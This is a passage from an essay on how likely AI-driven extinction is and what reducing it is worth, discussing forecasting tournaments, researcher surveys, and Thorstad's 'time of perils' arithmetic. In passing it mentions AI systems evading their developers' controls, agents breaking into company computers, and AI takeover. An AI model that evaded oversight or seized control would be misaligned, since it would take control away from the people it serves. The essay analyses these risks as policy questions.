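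If the finding holds more widely, longtermism doesn't explain why people disagree about the *size* of the risk. A longtermist and a critic could settle the probability without first agreeing about the value of future generations. But podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the models had to infer more than two-fifths of the speakers' value premises because they were left unstated. Human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Koçak and colleagues also don't claim to know people's private reasons, and hopes or fears can influence a forecast.

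### Were the forecasters right about AI progress?

Nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet, but by 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance AI experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
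| Result on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. But both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts made the larger errors there.

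If the superforecasters' only mistake was to doubt that AGI was coming, their own answers suggest that correcting it would raise their estimate of extinction to about 1%, the figure they gave assuming AGI by 2070. To argue for 10%, someone would have to show that the superforecasters were also wrong about what AGI would do, and test scores are poor evidence of that.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than the simple rule of assuming nothing would change. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and how worried they were about the long run. So we can't yet use a good record on short-range questions, which is the main reason to listen to superforecasters, to decide whose view of extinction to trust.

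A more worried group did fairly well on forecasts for 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which covers forecasts for the same year, describes respondents who mostly had some experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction. These results weaken the suspicion that worried people simply believe hype, but they cover only one year, and accurate forecasts of next year's models don't show that someone is right about whether AI will take over.

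The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasters had not seen the newer systems. When the institute went back to a few of them in May 2023, most kept their old estimates. By contrast, the estimate of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reports this in *The Extinction Tournament*, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He thought the participants' arguments were bad, but he felt he ought to defer to so many careful people, as he would want someone who doubted the moon landings to do, and he ended up at 20–25%.

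### Surveys and the effect of wording

A larger group has answered similar questions without months of debate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median researcher gave about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely bad.

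The answers depended heavily on the wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how Grace and colleagues asked. The forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive varied much more. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when they were asked whether machines could fully take over every *occupation*. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to explain. The task date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

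Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. She may be right, and critics shouldn't dismiss the survey as a straw poll, but even a perfect sample would show only what AI researchers believe. Their training in building AI systems is relevant to whether those systems could become dangerous, but it doesn't teach them to predict how governments and armies will respond.

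According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, members of the public surveyed by the institute gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. A change that large would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute replied that tournament participants would probably be less affected, because they either had settled views or were used to probabilities. That seems reasonable, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, we couldn't in practice tell a risk of 3% from one of 0.003%.

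Wording effects much smaller than a thousandfold can still matter, and more careful surveys have problems with wording too. In June 2025 the institute launched a standing panel of AI experts, which it described in *Introducing LEAP*. One question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A reader complained that the institute had reported these answers as though they were the probabilities of the scenarios. A panelist who predicts that 60% will choose "slow" may be almost certain that progress will be slow, but expect the other 40% to disagree. The institute agreed to change part of its wording.

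### Are the numbers worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on these probability estimates at all. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three possible grounds for a probability and argue that people forecasting AI existential risk have none.

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is induction from past cases. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk because thousands of similar people have driven before her, but humanity has never met an advanced AI, and no past event is similar enough to stand in for one. Another way is deduction from a theory, as when a casino works out the odds from the shape of the dice. Nobody has a theory like that for advanced AI. Carlsmith had to guess the probability of each of his six premises, so they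 don't provide one. That leaves personal judgement, which we can reasonably trust when the person has a good track record. Superforecasters have a record, but only on questions that resolve within a year or two, about far more familiar events.

Even if extinction could happen repeatedly, it would be hard to build a track record of forecasting such rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none happens. That outcome had a 37% chance if her estimates were right, and a 90% chance if the true risk of each disaster was only 0.1%. So even 100 forecasts would give us only weak evidence about whether she had exaggerated the risk tenfold.

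Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating 3% or 10% as a measurement. Their argument applies equally to 0.38%, because a low estimate needs grounds too. It therefore leaves open a wide range of estimates and doesn't support the claim that the risk is negligible.

The usual reply is that policymakers have to act on some estimate, whether or not they write it down. A government that does nothing about AI behaves as if the risk were too small to be worth reducing. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, and would do some good even if the risk were tiny. This is sensible advice where such policies exist. For example, better computer security and inspections of AI companies would help against ordinary crime and shoddy products as well as against an AI takeover.

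Some spending directed only at catastrophes may pass a similar test. By Shulman and Thornley's method, $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself on Ord's figures if it removed only about 1/700 of a decade's risk from AI. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, so the money would have to remove a twentieth of that risk. That would be a large reduction for research grants to achieve, though they would need to achieve less if they also prevented smaller disasters.

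Other choices depend on which estimate is right. A long global ban on advanced AI would be easy to justify if disaster is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but very hard to justify for the sake of people alive today if the risk is 0.38% and the ban would delay medical advances. No policy does well at both ends of that range. A longtermist has less need to know which estimate is right, because even 0.38% is almost four times the risk that Greaves and MacAskill assumed. However, her guess at what each dollar achieves has no better track record than the risk estimates.

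Better forecasting might narrow the range of estimates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls for a new generation of forecasting tournaments, because long-term debates stall when nobody has a reliable way to weigh competing claims. Forecasters could focus on events that would precede a catastrophe and could be checked within a few years. For AI, these might include how often systems evade their developers' controls and how long it takes anyone to notice. This would help only if the two sides made different predictions about these events. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, according to a passage quoted below the institute's announcement.

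An official who has to decide before then could average the estimates, weighting each by how plausible she finds it. If she gives equal weight to 0.38% and Ord's 10%, she should act on a risk of about 5%, although the two figures don't measure quite the same outcome. Nearly all of that 5% comes from Ord's estimate. If she then moves 5% of the weight to someone who is certain of disaster, the average rises to almost 10%. A critic could fairly object that this method gives the most influence to whoever makes the highest estimate. But ignoring that person would be a mistake if he is right, and she has no track record to help her decide how much weight he deserves.

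## Does a dangerous century make reducing risk more valuable?

Thorstad (2022) argued that the higher longtermists think existential risk is, the harder it becomes to show that reducing it has astronomical value, meaning far more value than fighting poverty or disease. Many longtermists think a high risk makes reducing it more valuable, as an official who settles on a high estimate of AI risk probably will, but Thorstad argued that they often have this backwards. He presented the argument in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, a talk to effective altruists in Oxford, and developed it in a paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts longtermists' ethics and their use of expected value, so they can't answer him by defending either.

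### If the danger never ends

Thorstad starts from a simple model that Ord published in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century brings the same chance of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only 4v. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999v.

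Suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later centuries. The chance of extinction falls from r to (1 − f)r, so their effort makes the difference with probability f × r. When it does, it saves this century and whatever follows, which is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The expected gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Cutting risk by a given proportion is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gives a 2% chance of saving a future worth 5v. Cutting a 1% risk by a tenth gives a 0.1% chance of saving a future worth 100v. Both are worth 0.1v, because a higher risk makes the chance of saving the future larger but reduces the value of that future by the same factor.

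Someone might prefer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points, since halving a 20% risk could be much harder than halving a 2% one. That comparison weakens the pessimist's case for reducing risk even further. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and v when it is 1%.

For someone who counts only people alive today, reducing risk is more valuable in a more dangerous century, as most people would expect. Cutting a 20% risk of extinction by a tenth saves 160 million of them in expectation, while cutting a 1% risk by a tenth saves 8 million. Thorstad directs his argument at longtermists, for whom the value of reducing risk depends on what happens after this century.

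For a longtermist who accepts the model, how AI compares with other risks still matters, even though the overall level of risk is irrelevant. If AI accounts for half of the total risk, removing a tenth of AI risk removes a twentieth of the total and is worth 0.05v. If AI accounts for a twentieth of the total, the same effort is worth 0.005v.

A tenth of a century's value is still about a billion lives if each century contains ten billion, but no donor can cut existential risk by a tenth. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $100 given to AI safety lowers the risk by one in a trillion. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the future contains 50 billion expected lives, so the gift saves 0.05 lives in expectation. That is twice as many as $100 spent on bednets would save, but far below the 100 lives they calculated for a future of 10^14 lives. A donor who thought Greaves and MacAskill had overestimated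 the gift's effect threefold would buy bednets.

Thorstad doesn't believe the risk is 20%, and in *Podcast interview with David Thorstad on existential risk* he argues that it is much lower than many effective altruists think. This is consistent with his argument about value, because a low risk doesn't make risk reduction astronomically valuable either. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 in every century, the future is long, but there is little risk to remove, and cutting it by a tenth is still worth 0.1v.

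He then tries to strengthen the pessimist's case by assuming that later centuries are better than this one. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the Nth century is worth v, N times v, and so on.

| Value of the Nth century | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
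| N³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

The last row might describe a civilisation spreading through space in every direction. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable in every column, but the increase is enormous for optimists and modest for pessimists, who don't expect humanity to last long enough to enjoy much of that growth. For pessimists, making every future century safer doesn't add much value either. With a 20% risk per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in all centuries is worth about 0.56v, and even cutting it by nine-tenths is worth only 45v.

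### If the danger ends soon

Pessimists can avoid these results if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations might pass through a "time of perils" after inventing technologies that could destroy them. He thought those that learned to limit these technologies would survive. Thorstad uses the phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

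Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries and S is the value of the safe future that follows. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed f × v. The second part is the chance that the effort saves humanity now, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by S, the value of the safe future. If the later risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, S is 9,999v. The table again shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

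| Length of the dangerous period | 20% risk during it | 1% risk during it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 200v | 10v |
| 5 centuries | 82v | 9.6v |
| 10 centuries | 27v | 9.1v |
| 20 centuries | 3.0v | 8.3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 6.2v |

The pessimist has twenty times as much reason as the optimist to reduce the risk if the danger lasts one century, but less reason if it lasts 20 centuries. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad wrote that optimists about risk should care more about reducing it. A commenter pointed out that this fails when the danger is short. The safe-future part of the formula is largest when r is 1/N, so at Ord's risk of one in six, a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable only if the danger will last less than about 600 years.

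Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day this year. If each can expect a long life after surviving that period, the first should spend heavily on getting through Saturday. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does on Saturday, so she might do better to enjoy the day.

Later risk also has to be close to zero. If risk fell from 20% to 1% per century after this one, the cut would be worth only 2v. At a constant 20% per century, humanity would have about a one in five billion chance of lasting 100 centuries. Yet the cautious figure of 10^14 future lives is equivalent to ten billion lives in each of 10,000 centuries. A pessimist who uses that figure is therefore implicitly predicting lasting safety. She needs a reason for that prediction, since new technology created most of the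 danger and people will presumably keep inventing more of it.

### Wiser or richer societies

Ord hopes that humanity will mature and acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a 2,000-fold fall in risk, from 20% to 1 in 10,000. He takes the example of unity, which would lead a government to care about everyone in the world and not only its own people. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so their governments would have less than seven times as many people to protect. The government of a country with 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many. Thorstad therefore thinks unity could make reducing risk at most twenty times as important to a government.

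That calculation shows how much more a united world might care about the danger, but not how much safer it would be. A single world government would have no rival to race, which might eliminate some dangers. But Ord estimates that removing the threat of war between great powers would cut total risk by only about a tenth, which suggests that having no rival would not be enough.

Thorstad is equally doubtful about patience. Some countries have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to represent future generations, and these have increased attention to climate change. But a government that imposed great sacrifices for the distant future would need voters to accept them.

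Wealth might do more than wisdom. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that existential risk could rise as societies grow and then fall towards zero, as some kinds of pollution seem to do. In his model, risk is proportional to

C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is what people consume, H is what they produce to keep themselves safe, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If both are 1 and consumption doubles while safety output quadruples, the risk halves. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible society moves workers and scientists into safety.

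Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has three objections. First, consumption drives the danger in the model, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and Aschenbrenner's proofs may not hold if technology is the cause. Second, safety research can also create danger. A machine that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it, which is why Ord opposes developing such a machine. Third, society in the model spends its resources in the best way, while in reality each country would rather leave the expense to others.

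### Settling other planets

Sagan and Elon Musk have both presented space settlement as a way to survive. If humanity had five settlements, each with an independent 20% chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be about 1 in 3,000.

But the chances may not be independent. Settling Mars would protect people from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over the Earth would be stopped by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". If there were even a 1% chance per century of a catastrophe that could reach every settlement, existential risk could not fall below 1%, which isn't low enough.

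Settlements around other stars would be safer, because even a threat travelling at the speed of light would take years to reach them. A reader of the forum post suggested that the number of settlements might double every century, reaching about a million in 2,000 years. Thorstad replied that the nearest star is more than four light years away and that each settlement would need enough people and supplies to survive.

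They also disagreed about pandemics. The reader thought an engineered disease would have trouble reaching Mars before anyone noticed it, and would then have to spread between airlocked habitats. Thorstad answered that the diseases pessimists fear most would infect everyone unnoticed before becoming deadly. Settlement would probably protect better against laboratory accidents than against deliberate attacks, since attackers could plan to infect the travellers too. Another reader added that sending weapons between planets may be easier than building trust between them.

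### A superintelligence that ends the danger

The most popular argument for expecting lasting safety is based on AI. Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote to his paper because it raises too many questions for one article, and he says in a forum post that it becomes more important if the other arguments fail.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay replying to him, distinguishes recurring risks from risks that people face only during a transition. An asteroid could strike in any century. But if humanity builds superintelligence and survives, it may never face that danger from AI again. Treating AI as a recurring risk therefore exaggerates the chance that it will eventually destroy humanity.

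Surviving AI would not be enough, however, because the other dangers would remain. Suppose existential risk is one in six this century and 7.5% in each later century, roughly Ord's total for everything except AI. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth only about 0.2v. For the cut to be worth hundreds of times as much, AI would also have to protect people from engineered diseases, war and later technologies.

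Carl Shulman, who wrote the American cost-benefit analysis with Thornley, thinks it probably could. In a comment that another reader reposted below Thorstad's forum post, he says he expects aligned AI to block misaligned AI, cheap detectors and sterilisation to stop pathogens, and AI police to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thinks there is more than a 50% chance that a surviving civilisation will reach such a state.

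Greaves and MacAskill fear that a dictator might also build an AI police force that nobody can overthrow, so the technology that made humanity permanently safe could also take away its freedom for good. Unless the lasting order is a good one, Shulman's forecast doesn't support the claim that survival is enormously valuable, and the order's designers may have only one chance to get it right. The AI would also have to keep its good values for millions of years. One forum reader thought this would require exceptionally good alignment, especially if distant settlements had their own AIs with different aims.

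Longtermists who rank AI as the largest existential risk often believe it could become powerful enough either to end humanity's control of the future or to make that future last. These beliefs are connected, since a system that could defeat every human defence could probably also protect humanity very well if that were its goal. The connection can raise the expected value of reducing the risk. If the danger and the lasting safety depended on two independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, there would be only a 1% chance that both were true. If they depend on the same assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%.

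But this also means that if we are wrong about what AI can do, we could be wrong about both the danger and the safety that is supposed to follow. Evidence that AI is dangerous is also weaker evidence that it will later make us safe. OpenAI's agents showed in July that AI systems can break into a company's computers, but nobody has shown that any system could keep every computer and laboratory secure for a thousand centuries. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require superintelligence, and AI might cause a catastrophe without ever being able to prevent all the others. Someone who expects gradual progress could therefore believe that AI poses a 10% risk and still have little reason to expect it to end the time of perils. She would still have a strong case for protecting people alive today, but not for treating the value of survival as astronomical.

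### How likely does lasting safety have to be?

Longtermists often reply that they need only a small chance of lasting safety. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5–10%, but acknowledges that this is a subjective judgement.

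Whether 1% is enough depends on how safe later centuries would be. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 1% chance that it then falls sharply. If the later risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, this chance adds 2v to the value of cutting today's risk by a tenth. If the later risk is one in a million, it adds 200v, and if it is one in a billion, 200,000v. Almost all the value comes from the most optimistic possibilities, so a longtermist who relies on them must be willing to act on small chances of enormous futures.

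Thorstad concedes in the forum discussion that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong enough time of perils would often make reducing risk astronomically valuable. He answers that the advantage longtermists claim is finite, and that several doubts together could eliminate it. If the best longtermist project looks 10^15 times better than the best short-term one, a one-in-100,000 chance of lasting safety reduces this to 10^10 times. Doubts about ethics and about whether the future will be good reduce it further, and may eventually leave no advantage.

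He also points out that danger might return. If risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century but jumped back to 20% in one century out of every twenty, humanity could expect to last about 100 centuries instead of 10,000. Most of the value of surviving this century would then be lost.

His boldest answer is that quantities very rarely rise sharply, then fall almost to nothing and stay there forever, so without a specific argument, people might reasonably give this pattern less than a one-in-a-billion chance. A forum reader objected that every forecast looks surprising once someone accepts that risk has jumped from very low to very high. It would also be strange for risk to stay at 20% for thousands of years. A patient with a dangerous infection usually dies or recovers, rather than facing a one-in-five chance of death in every period of a long life. Another reader replied that risk might rise and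 fall repeatedly, or change so rarely that the present level would persist. The first reader admitted that he had overlooked repeated swings, but still denied that anyone could reach such extreme odds without evidence. He seems right about that, because there are too few comparable cases to support a figure like one in a billion.

A further objection is that survival is evidence of safety. If people expect a basketball team to win 30% of its games and it wins most of them, it was probably better than they thought. Similarly, if people are still alive in 80 centuries, the risk per century was probably lower than 20% all along.

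This is correct, but it doesn't necessarily make reducing risk more valuable. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 1 in 10,000 in every century. After 20 centuries, about 99% of the worlds with survivors would be the safer kind. Yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in both kinds of world, and so 0.1v overall. Multiplying the average cut in risk, about one percentage point, by the value of the average future, about 5,000v, would give 50v, which is 500 times too much, because it combines the danger of one kind of world with the long future of the other. The multiplication is legitimate only if the danger and the long future can belong to the same world, as they do when AI is dangerous now and protects people later.

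### Errors in the arithmetic

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that longtermists make three errors that cause reducing risk to look more valuable than it is. He says they confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all periods, ignore the background risk from other threats, and neglect how populations change. He discussed all three again in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical.

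Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives for cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point shows how the first error can arise. The figure is right if the cut applies to the total risk over the billion years he supposes humanity could last. But if a project makes only this century safer, humanity must still survive ten million later centuries. Humanity would need an average risk below about 1 in 540,000 per century to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long.

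Background risk matters even within this century. If a programme prevents an AI catastrophe in 2050 and a pandemic kills everyone in 2070, the programme has extended humanity's survival by only twenty years. Multiplying the reduction in AI risk by the whole value of the future assumes that no other catastrophe will cut that future short.

Not every longtermist calculation makes these mistakes. The Global Priorities Institute allowed for later catastrophes when it gave humanity only a 0.1% chance of lasting as long as the Earth is habitable. The dispute in that case is whether 0.1% is reasonable. If the risk of extinction were constant, it would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million per century to give a 0.1% chance of lasting that long. But someone could also reach 0.1% by assigning a small probability to a future with almost no risk.

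The objection about population would matter even if humanity were perfectly safe. Longtermists' estimates usually assume at least ten billion lives in every future century, but standard demographic models generally project that population will decline, perhaps permanently, because people have fewer children as countries develop. If ten billion people were born this century and births halved in each century after that, only about ten billion more people would be born in all later centuries combined, so lasting safety would be worth about as much as one more century like this one.

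In his reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would avoid every other catastrophe before reaching it. Together these make reducing risk 100 times less valuable than if both were certain. He also supposes a 1% chance that people will try to create as many happy lives as possible, which divides the value by another 100. He thinks these reductions hardly matter when 10^52 lives are possible.

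His conclusion depends on starting with such a large number. If we start from the 10^14 lives of a humanity that stays on Earth, the same discounts leave 10^10, and Greaves and MacAskill's $100 gift saves 0.01 lives, less than half of what bednets achieve. He largely accepts this, saying that people who start with lower estimates and have other doubts about longtermism might reasonably change their minds. He also thinks the true expected number is far above 10^52, and possibly infinite. One commenter replied that if any chance of infinite value makes an action infinitely valuable, then so is every other action, because each leaves some chance of that outcome.

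Bentham's Bulldog has a better reply, which doesn't require lasting safety. A civilisation that survived only another 10,000 years could still contain vast numbers of happy digital minds. By Newberry's estimates, the Earth could support 10,000 times as many lives per century with digital minds as without them. If that increase comes next century and the risk stays at 20% per century forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 800v, four times as much as in the one-century time of perils.

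Thorstad's growth models leave out this possibility because value rises gradually in them. A longtermist can therefore accept that humanity will probably die out within a few thousand years and still put an enormous value on surviving this century. But her argument would depend on AI creating the population as well as the danger, and on copied software being able to be conscious and live well. If she doubted that it could, and didn't expect lasting safety either, she would have to put the value of reducing risk close to 0.1v.
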